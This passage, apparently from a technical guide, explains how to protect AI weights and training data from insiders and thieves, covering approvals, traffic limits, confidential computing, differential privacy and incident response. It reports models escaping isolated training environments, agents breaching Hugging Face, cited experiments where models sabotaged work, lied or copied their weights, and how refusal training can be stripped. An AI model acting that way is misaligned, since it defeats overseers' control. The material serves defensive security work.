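Sometimes a person needs the whole file, for example to set up a new data centre. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each such copy, and would set the number of copies in advance. It would also require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Requiring more than one approver stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen credential. At the shop, requiring an administrator to approve changes to the build script would close the path from the notebooks to the released weights.

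A thief who controls two employees' laptops can propose a change on one and approve it on the other overnight. At level 4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the weight interface's code, so that more people have a chance to see them.

Requiring a second approval delays urgent repairs, and a second person must be available at weekends. People who approve many routine requests also stop reading them. If an approver reads one request in five, a malicious one has an 80 per cent chance of getting through unread. The requirement can also fail for technical reasons, such as when one person has two accounts, the code system has a button that forces a change through, or someone can reach the file without using the approval tool. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval.

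### Limit outgoing traffic

A limit on outgoing traffic still helps when a thief has got past everything else, because a large file takes time to send:

time = size in bits / rate in bits per second.

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. The slower rate gives staff a reasonable chance to notice the copying. The table adds three of the shop's files, and its last column uses RAND's example of a limit for a server where researchers may run any code.

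| Artifact | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 571 years |
| The shop's weights | 400 MB | 3.2 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 42 days |
| The shop's cleaned emails | 160 MB | 1.3 seconds | 2.1 minutes | 17 days |
| A settings file | 20 KB | Under a second | Under a second | 3 minutes |

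A settings file is small enough to get through any transfer limit that leaves a server usable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training method can also leak without the network, for instance from a screen that someone else can see. Transfer limits also leave datasets exposed, because a thief gains something from each record, and even at 400 kilobytes an hour he could take 500 emails of 800 bytes every hour. RAND doubts that 1 per cent of a model's weights would be of much use to anyone, but warns that a quarter of them might be enough for some designs.

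Compression can weaken the limit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) claim that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100, although they ran their main tests on small models. RAND advises setting the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

A team needs a limit on total output as well as on each person's. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 gigabyte of output a month, with no more than, say, 50 accounts. One stolen account would then need 2,000 months to send out 2 terabytes of weights. All 50 together would need 40 months, or four if a copy a tenth of the size were enough for the thief. They could send 600 gigabytes a year, whereas RAND's example of a ceiling for the total is 1 per cent of the weights a year, which is 20 gigabytes for this model.

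Once the limit covers every connection, it restricts customers too. RAND's level 4 would cap the yearly total at about 5 per cent of the size of the weights, or 100 gigabytes here. At four bytes per token, this allows some 137,000 replies of 500 tokens a day. The shop would never reach that number, but a popular chatbot would exceed it. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to them.

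*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a compromise that relies on text compressing much better than weights. The strongest model stays behind a strict limit on outgoing data and only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply for the customer. Customers would then depend on how well the weaker model writes and chooses its questions.

Traffic limits fail when data can leave by a route they don't cover, such as a backup line, a portable disk or a transfer between two accounts at the same cloud company. Complete isolation can fail in the same way. In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a mistake in configuring DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's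 *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even a response this fast needs a slow connection to limit a theft, because in 18 minutes a thief could send 135 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second but only 1.35 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. On an ordinary server, an administrator can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor blocks the operating system and the administrator from reading this area's memory, which it encrypts with a key that stays in the chip. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the link to the GPU needs encryption too, and the GPU must block outside access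 to its own memory.

The owner of the weights may be far away and needs to know that the machine is what it claims to be. The check is called remote attestation:

1. The owner sends the machine a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The chip computes hashes of its built-in software and of the program in the protected area. It signs them, together with the random number, with a private key that the manufacturer vouches for.
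3. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with a list of approved programs.
4. If everything matches, the owner's key service sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.

RAND is stricter about the last step and calls for the key to be generated inside the protected area and stay there, so that no key service holds a copy an attacker could steal. It also calls for the area to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response, because a flaw in approved code could still leak the weights.

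Under this arrangement, an administrator can still switch the machine off, delete the encrypted files, send the model questions, and watch how much data moves and when. If the list of approved programs includes an old version with a known flaw, he may be able to load it. If he controls the list, he can approve a program that prints the weights. The list therefore needs two approvers, neither of whom runs the machines.

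An attacker who can open a server's case can place a small circuit board between its processor and memory. In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks that work this way: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. They defeated protections in Intel and AMD processors by exploiting the fact that these processors encrypt the same content at the same memory address in the same way each time. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys used in attestation, the check an owner uses to confirm that a machine is protected. With those keys, an unprotected machine could pass the check. TEE.fail also showed that this could undermine the protection of Nvidia GPUs, which relies partly on the processor's attestation. Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

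The attacks require physical access to the server, so confidential computing remains useful against a thief who has only an administrator's password, but it can't replace locked racks and guards. RAND had already noted in 2024 that the GPU versions lacked protection against physical attacks and might not be ready for production, although its experts overwhelmingly saw the technology as the next step. It still needs work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-resistant hardware module made specially for weights eighth.

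Researchers notice the restrictions mostly when something breaks. Debugging tools normally work by reading a program's memory, which the protected area does not allow. Every new program also needs an audit before it can access the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels combine these controls with many others. Each level includes everything below it and aims at one of RAND's five classes of attacker.

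| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption | Low, mostly standard products |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews | Thorough but ordinary good practice |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, two approvals, regular vetting | Researchers lose free access to the weights |
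| 4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | Much slower work, and perhaps changes to data centres |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence | Years of development, probably with government help |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At Level 3, the organisation checks every employee's background and screens those with access to weights every six months. Security staff read samples of the traffic to and from the weights, and outside testers receive an employee's credentials to see what they can reach. Employees need an easy way to report concerns about colleagues. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases that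 ended in conviction, people had noticed troubling behaviour before the arrest.

The same level requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the staff, whichever is larger. That team would outnumber the 12 people in the shop's access table. The shop can still adopt the restricted interface and the second approver, which take few resources.

RAND does not estimate what levels 4 and 5 would cost. It says level 4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and suspects that standard cloud services can't meet it. In 2024 it called level 5 "currently not possible". Level 5 would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault. Thiergart, who wants American laboratories to have the option of level 5, says that the strict separation of information typical of secret government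 programmes would reduce the industry's productivity too much. She leaves open whether customers could still use a model secured at level 5.

Protecting methods at levels 4 and 5 disrupts daily work even more, because methods are in people's heads and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights than its methods could reasonably aim for level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the methods.

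The levels rest on the judgement of about 30 experts rather than on measured rates of theft. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Companies don't publish their levels, but Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with some far behind.

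### What developers and the EU promise about insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic put into effect its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant for models that could help people make dangerous weapons. The standard covers basic insider risk but explicitly excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The shop's administrators fit that description. Anthropic also said it was limiting outgoing traffic from the places where it keeps weights and requiring two people to authorise access to the weights.

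Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's security levels. It recommends higher levels for the ability to speed up or automate AI research than for most other dangerous abilities. For some abilities it recommends only level 2, which by RAND's definition does not cover insider threats.

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, and its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) set out the principle that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated systems. These measures address models that try to escape.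 An isolated network also makes it harder for an employee to send weights out, but it doesn't restrict which employees may open the file.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. Its measures include background checks on people who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Companies have some freedom to use other measures that achieve the same goal, and the Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. Anthropic set a limit on how well-placed an insider its controls must stop, but the Code does not specify one.

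Companies revise these documents often, and the wording from Anthropic and Google DeepMind dates from 2025. A customer relying on a promise about insiders should ask for the current version and read its exclusions first.

### AI agents as holders of credentials

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, needs credentials for the systems it works on. OpenAI's employees can give models used internally access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. An agent given all of this has as much access as many engineers.

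In their memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat misaligned models as insider risks. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged work, lied about what they had done or tried to copy their own weights, but concede that behaviour in contrived tests may not appear in real use. Defenders have reason to limit an agent's access either way, because an attacker can also steal the agent's credential or trick the agent into misusing it.

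The controls for staff also apply to agents, with small changes. Each agent gets its own identity instead of borrowing its user's, and a token that expires when the task ends. It can read only what the task requires, and a person approves exceptions. Approval from a second agent would not be a reliable check, since the same hidden instruction might mislead both. Waiting for a person does reduce the speed that made the agent attractive.

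In Gekker and colleagues' paper, experts ranked rules for agents' permissions third in importance. One co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for supervising agents, and according to the paper's disclosure, such recommendations could expand the company's market.

An agent's access needs to be limited even if the agent can be stopped quickly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. In that time, an agent can send out 4.4 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second, enough for ten copies of the shop's weights.

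### Evidence that the controls work

A policy states only what a company intends, so to find out whether a control works, someone has to try to get around it and record what happened.

| Control | What a policy might promise | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Weights stay on approved servers | A search of storage, backups and laptops that also finds dummy files the tester hid there |
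| Short-lived, device-bound keys | Keys expire after an hour | An expired token fails, and a fresh one fails on another machine |
| Separate administration | Administrators don't read data | A tester with an administrator's account fails to open a file or to make himself a reader, and someone outside the group gets an alert |
| Restricted interface | Staff never handle weights | A tester with a researcher's account and a month of permitted calls can't rebuild any layer |
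| Two approvals | Two people approve every copy | Approvers reject improper requests that a tester slipped in among the real ones |
| Traffic limit | Servers send at most 10 megabits per second | A dummy file as large as the weights takes 18.5 days by every route, and an alarm sounds long before then |
| Confidential computing | Only approved code sees the weights | The key service refuses a machine with an altered program or an outdated one |

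The defender can also repeat her tracing and compare the counts. If the shop replaces the key in its tracker and requires approval for changes to the build script, the number of people who can read the released weights falls from eight to two, and the number who can read the checkpoints falls from 12 to two. The number who can read the cleaned emails falls only from 12 to eight, because the six data scientists can still open them from their notebooks.

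RAND's level 4 includes testing through both automated and manual attempts to get weights out. If every attempt fails, the number of attempts still matters, because after 20 independent failures the true chance of success could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to attempts of the same kind. RAND also has testers attack each independent layer of defence separately, assuming the others have already been breached, and counts one broken layer as a failure of the whole system.

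Replaying a past attack is another useful way to test monitors. OpenAI ran its new monitors on the agents' recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. But the engineers already knew what that attack looked like, so the replay can't show how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

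Outside testers are more likely to try attacks that the engineers did not expect. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested OpenAI's security for three weeks and found a number of weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини* (2026). To show that repairs had removed those weaknesses, the testers would have to repeat the same attacks and fail.

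## Making stolen artifacts reveal less

Access controls make theft less likely. A team can also change what it keeps and how it trains its models, so a thief who gets past the controls learns less. The easiest measure is to delete files that nobody needs.

### Keeping less

Suppose the mail-order shop's product logs 500 emails a day. A log that goes back two years holds 365,000 emails, and one from which staff delete each entry after 30 days holds 15,000. A thief who copies the shorter log once gets 96 per cent fewer emails. Deleting entries protects less against an insider who stays, because he can copy each day's entries before they disappear. After a year he would have 197,500 emails, including the 15,000 in the log when he started. The shop can also delete old checkpoints, starting with those that predate a customer's request for erasure.

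Duplicate records are worth removing because, in the tests on open models described earlier, passages with many copies were much easier to extract. Part of that difference may arise because frequently copied text, such as a licence notice, tends to be predictable anyway. But *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also describes models as particularly sensitive to repeated examples, and *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reports that removing duplicates reduces privacy risks.

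A program that compares whole emails will miss many of the shop's duplicates. If 40 replies quote the same complaint, each is still a different email, so the program has to remove quoted text or search for long shared passages. One copy of the complaint will remain, and the model may still memorise it. According to the 2021 work, deduplication isn't enough for bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in training data.

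### A limit on what one record can change

Deduplication makes memorisation less likely without setting a limit on it. Differential privacy sets one. A training program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from random choices the program makes during training. For example, S might be the set of all models that give a certain customer's email a loss below 2. If 1 per cent of training runs without the email produce such a model, then at ε = 2 at most 7.4 per cent plus δ of the runs with the email can produce one.

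The number δ allows for rare failures and must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 200,000 emails, a δ of 1 in 200,000 would permit a program that publishes one email picked at random.

The limit applies to one record, so a defender has to decide what counts as a record. If each email is a record, a customer who wrote four emails contributes four records, and each can multiply the probability by up to e^ε. An ε of 2 for each email therefore gives her the weaker protection of an ε of 8.

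Duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the same document could appear in the training data up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. The limit for seven copies of a sequence could therefore be as weak as ε = 14.

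### Private gradient descent, step by step

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD.

1. The program picks a batch at random, including each email independently with a small probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each email in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, the program shortens it to C and keeps its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
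4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
5. It divides by the batch size B and updates the weights:

   w_new = w_old − (η/B) · ( Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise )

6. After the last update, an accounting program works out the total ε for all the steps at a chosen δ.

Clipping ensures that one email can change the total by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of emails in the batch, so it degrades the model less when the batch is large. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. The shop has only 200,000 emails, so the noise would degrade its model more.

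The provable limit on privacy loss, ε, depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) report in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that adding up the ε of every training step gives a total far above 10,000 for an accurate network, while better methods prove a value below 10 for the same training.

The same researchers tested some mistakes that are easy to make. A program that clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient reported an ε of 1.27, but their test showed that the true value was above 35. Clipping without adding noise gave no useful privacy, with lower bounds on ε ranging from 23 to 41 in a test that could show at most 44. They also detected the flaw in a program that drew its noise from only 100 possible random seeds. A similar error, reusing a seed, had appeared in the official example code of JAX,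 a widely used machine-learning library.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The accounting program computes ε as if the trainer published every noisy update, though few trainers do. Researchers make this assumption because they know how to add up the leakage from steps an observer can see, but have no general method for working out what a neural network's final weights reveal by themselves.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker has the noisy updates, which helps a defender whose repository leaks. The same limit applies to anything calculated from those updates, including every checkpoint and the optimizer state. If a thief subtracts two successive checkpoints to recover a gradient, he gets only the noisy one.

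The guarantee does not cover the emails, the prompt logs, the loss for each email in the experiment tracker, or any gradient that an engineer saved before the program added noise. It also holds only if the random numbers and the choice of emails for each batch stay secret. If a noisy entry is 1.7 and the thief can regenerate the noise of 0.9 from a seed in the settings file, he can subtract it to get the true entry, 0.8.

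This conflicts with the tampering check described earlier, in which a defender repeats part of the training and compares the results, because an exact repeat needs the same noise. The defender can keep the seed that generates the noise under separate credentials, which gives a thief one more thing to look for, or destroy it and give up exact repeats.

Developers often apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune an existing model. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a code-completion model. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and the model may still reproduce text it memorised during earlier training.

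### The limit in numbers

For membership inference, the definition gives

share of members found ≤ e^ε · false-alarm rate + δ.

The table assumes a negligible δ and an attacker who accepts 0.1 per cent false alarms.

| ε | e^ε | Most members he can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula allows 298 per cent, which sets no limit because it is above 100 per cent. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the records that the attacker fails to flag gives a limit of 99.97 per cent, which is almost useless as protection.

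The attacker described earlier has 100,000 leaked emails, and the shop trained on 1,000 of them. His test raises 99 false alarms. At ε = 2 it can find about seven members on average, so only about 7 per cent of the emails he flags would be members, compared with 50 per cent in the earlier example.

An ε of 8 can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. Suppose a thief wants a random six-digit order number that occurs in one email and nowhere else. If the model were trained without that email, he would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the number. Including the email raises his chance to at most 2,981 in a million, or about 0.3 per cent, plus δ. A defender who worries about order numbers can therefore accept a larger ε than one who has to hide that a customer wrote at all.

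### What audits measure

The guarantee is an upper limit, and the real leakage may be much lower. An audit estimates it from below. The auditor tries to tell models whose training data included a certain record from models whose data did not, and converts the success rate into the smallest ε that would allow it. Ignoring δ, a test that finds 10 per cent of members at 0.1 per cent false alarms requires an ε of at least

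ln(0.10 / 0.001) ≈ 4.6.

The shop's planted emails gave this result in the earlier example. Even at the unfavourable ends of the two intervals, 8 per cent and 0.18 per cent, the calculated lower bound on ε is 3.8. If the shop had claimed an ε of 2, its training code would probably contain a fault. A formal audit needs more careful statistics because all the planted emails share one training run, but *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes methods that obtain a valid lower bound from a single run.

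Auditors use "white-box" in another sense. In *Beyond Membership* (2025), it means that the observer can see the intermediate models during training, so a thief who has only the final weights would not have white-box access.

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) compared six increasingly powerful attackers, from one that saw only a model's output probabilities to one that saw every intermediate model, inserted its own gradients and chose the whole dataset. The 2023 audit used more efficient statistics and ordinary datasets. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined only final models but used worst-case starting weights.

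| Audit | What the observer has | Guaranteed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Output probabilities | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Every intermediate model, his own gradients and dataset | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Every update, and one gradient of his own | 8 | 5.8 to 7.1 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | The final model, and one record of his own | 8 | About 1.6 |
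| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | The final model, and his choice of starting weights | 10 | 5.0 to 7.2 |

The strongest observers come close to the guaranteed value, so better accounting can't lower that value much for them. The figures for final models are harder to interpret. The 1.6 found in 2023 came from the most revealing combination of network and data, and other combinations gave much less. But choosing the starting weights produced figures much higher than 1.6, which suggests that a low result can come from a weak attack as well as from a private model.

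In the 2021 tests, an attacker who inserted one harmful record did only slightly better when he saw all the intermediate models than when he saw only the final one. On shopping records with a guaranteed ε of 2, the ε measured from his attack rose from 0.25 to 0.37 once he could also change the record at each training step. A thief who copies the checkpoints after training can't make those changes.

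### Whether hiding checkpoints helps

If intermediate models add so little, a developer who deletes them might claim a smaller ε. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) give practical evidence for this in *The Last Iterate Advantage*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on chat data at three batch sizes. The standard accounting gave ε values of 8, 14 and 26, but audits of the final model measured 2.1, 2.1 and 2.0.

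They also offer a rough estimate that requires no audit. It assumes that the loss is linear, so a record's gradient never changes. The final weights then contain the sum of the record's contributions plus the sum of the noise. Suppose training takes 10,000 steps, a record enters 1 per cent of the batches, each contribution has size 1, and the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 1. The record adds about 100 to the total, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √10,000, which is also 100. Someone who sees only the total can't look for the individual steps that the record entered, as someone who sees every step can. For the Gemma 2 runs, this estimate gave about 6 at all three batch sizes, well above what the audits found.

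Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proved that hiding checkpoints doesn't always help. He constructed a loss function with which each update adds to a running tally of the evidence, stored in the weights. The final model then reveals as much as all the intermediate models together, and his audit matched the guaranteed ε. Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, and Steinke and colleagues call their own similar counterexamples highly artificial. Still, the result means that any proof that hiding checkpoints helps must be limited to certain losses. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) gives such a proof for smooth, bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks don't have.

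For ordinary networks, batch size may determine whether hiding training updates improves privacy. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) finds that hiding them adds no privacy when the batch is large enough relative to the noise, but may help when the batch is small. Developers who train with differential privacy tend to choose large batches.

The shop should therefore report the ε calculated for an observer who sees everything. Deleting checkpoints takes little effort and probably reduces the actual leakage, but it doesn't protect against an insider who copied them during training.

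### The cost in quality

VaultGemma shows how much a model's benchmark scores drop when its developer uses private training from the start. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and GPT-2, from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
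| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs only about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier, but its researchers detected no memorisation when they prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages. Every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some. A failed extraction is weak evidence by itself, but here the mathematical limit provided by private training supports it.

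Differentially private models also get more facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, had it write texts, and used another model to check the claims in them. On articles about AI products, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. GPT-J scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these products. On science articles, the score fell only from 56.1 to 53.5 per cent.

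Those differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 on the AI articles could be chance. But human readers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's texts. The noise spreads the model's probabilities over more tokens, including wrong ones, and a fact has to occur several times in the data before the model learns it. The model would probably still learn the shop's returns policy, which is in thousands of emails, but it might give the wrong guarantee period for a product that customers rarely mention.

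Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models often had lower (better) perplexity than the non-private one while getting more facts wrong. Perplexity did not reveal these errors, so a team that tries private training should check the facts in the replies.

Newer methods somewhat reduce the loss of quality caused by the added noise. *DP-SelFT* (2026) applies the noisy updates only to selected parts of a model, and reports better quality than earlier methods at the same level of privacy.

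### Resisting crafted inputs

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data. It doesn't stop a thief from using the weights to craft adversarial examples, which is the purpose of adversarial training. At each training step, the program attacks its own current model and then trains on the altered inputs:

minimise over w the average of max L(w, x + d, y),

where the maximum covers every change d within the permitted size.

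The cat-and-dog classifier from earlier had 3,072 weights of size 0.01, which add up to 30.72, so changing every input by 0.016 could move its score by 0.49. If adversarial training finds weights whose sizes add up to 10, the same change could move the score by only 0.16. But the classifier then has to stop using many inputs that each helped a little, so it usually gets more unaltered pictures wrong. Training also takes longer, because an attack with seven steps adds seven forward and backward passes to each update, which then takes about eight times as much computation.

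The benefit does not depend on keeping the weights secret, since Mądry and colleagues' network kept some of its resistance even when the attacker used the network's weights to design the attack.

### Safeguards that a thief can remove

A thief may want to run the stolen model for purposes its developer forbids. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of this training are stored in the weights. The training changes how the model responds to such requests but does not necessarily remove the information needed to answer them. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

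Tamper-resistant training tries to stop later fine-tuning from restoring a model's harmful behaviour. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler attacks, which need no fine-tuning, can still defeat these defences if the model retains the knowledge behind that behaviour. It proposes a training method that makes both fine-tuning and the simpler attacks succeed less often.

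Developers' claims about these defences are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, attributes a reproducibility crisis to each study choosing its own attacks and measures of success. Developers should assume that a determined thief will remove the safeguards and that tamper resistance may at most delay this.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better in principle, because the thief then has to find it and teach it to the model himself. If the shop trains its model to follow the refund rules, a thief can undo that training on his copy, but the shop has less to fear because the copy can't grant refunds.

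### What has to stay secret

| Measure | If a thief has everything in the repository | What the measure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting logs and old checkpoints | Still works | No forgotten copies |
| Removing duplicates | The weights reveal less, but he can read the remaining copy in the dataset | Finding quoted and slightly altered text |
| Differential privacy | Still limits what the weights and checkpoints add, but he can read the dataset | Secret noise and batch choices |
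| Hiding checkpoints | Fails | Nobody having copied them |
| Adversarial training | Still works against the changes used in training | No secret |
| Training the model to refuse | He can remove it | Secret weights |
| Tamper-resistant training | May delay him | Attacks that its designers expected |
| Leaving dangerous material out | Works until he adds the material himself | No secret |

Differential privacy is therefore most useful when the weights are sent somewhere the data is not, such as a customer's own servers or a supplier's machines. At the shop, an administrator's credential gives access to both the cleaned emails and the weights, so private training would lower the model's quality without protecting customers from someone who stole that credential. It would protect them from someone who copied only the released model.

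## Responding to a suspected theft

Defenders rarely know at first what a thief took. They may know only that a credential leaked, and they have to act before finding out whether anyone used it.

### The order of work

1. Preserve the records. She copies the access logs to storage that the suspect credential can't reach and switches off automatic deletion. She also saves the permission lists, because deleting an account often deletes the record of what it could open.
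2. Establish what the credential could reach. She repeats the tracing described earlier, using the permissions that applied on each day since the leak. A permission that an administrator removed last week still counts, and so does any key inside a file that the credential could read.
3. Revoke it. She cancels every credential found in step 2, along with renewal tokens, open sessions and any keys that someone created since the leak. Then she tries the old ones to confirm that they fail.
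4. Check integrity. She compares the weights, data and code with the separate hash list before anyone trains on them or releases them.
5. Decide which artifacts to treat as public, which means planning as if every attacker had a copy.

If the thief may still be copying, the responder revokes the known credential as soon as the records are safe and traces any others afterwards. Watching him for longer might show which other accounts he controls, but he could copy all twenty of the mail-order shop's checkpoints in 32 minutes. In July 2026, commercial AI services blocked Hugging Face's analysis of its attack log because the log contained attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines.

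### What the credential allows and what the logs show

Let R be everything the credential could read, L everything that the logs show the thief reading, and A what he actually read. Then

L ⊆ A ⊆ R.

In the worst case, the thief read everything the account had access to. The defender can narrow this to the files that the logs show were read only if the logs are complete. The storage system must have recorded every read, by every route, for the whole period. The thief must also have had no way to alter the records, since deleting entries would hide some of the files that were read.

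Suppose an engineer at the shop accidentally pastes a token into a public web page on the morning of 1 June. The token gives read-only access to three checkpoints and the prompt log. An administrator revokes it late on 9 June. The shop began recording reads only on 4 June, so its records cover six of the nine days. The records for those six days are complete, and the token gave no access to them.

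The prompt log held 15,000 emails when the token leaked and gained 500 a day until the administrator revoked it.

| Artifact | Records for 4 to 9 June | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 18, saved in May | One complete download from an unfamiliar address | Someone outside the shop almost certainly has it |
| Checkpoint 19, saved in May | No reads | Unknown, so treat it as taken |
| Checkpoint 20, saved on 5 June | No reads | Nobody took it with this token |
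| The 16,500 emails logged by the end of 3 June | No reads | Unknown, so treat them as taken |
| The 3,000 emails logged later | No reads | Nobody took them with this token |

It would be wrong to reason that six quiet days out of nine make a theft of the emails unlikely. At 100 megabits per second, both May checkpoints and the log take less than four minutes to copy, and the gap lasted three days. Suppose the defender first thinks it as likely as not that someone copied the log, and that a thief would do so in the first three days with a probability of 80 per cent. Six days without a read then lower her estimate only to

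(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent.

Other records may help rule out some of what could have been taken during the gap. If a network counter shows that the storage system sent out only 100 megabytes in those three days, nobody downloaded all 400 megabytes of checkpoint 19's weights directly. The prompt log is small enough to have been part of that traffic.

The token was read-only, so she can also conclude that nobody used it to change the files, unless it led to an account with write access. A key in the prompt log could lead to one, so she would also have to trace everything that key opens.

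The shop should say publicly that 16,500 emails were exposed for three days and that it has no records from those days. A statement that it "found no evidence" of anyone copying the log would be true but misleading.

### What the shop can take back

The organization can replace a token, password or signing key. Replacing a signing key prevents further forgeries once every product has stopped trusting the old key.

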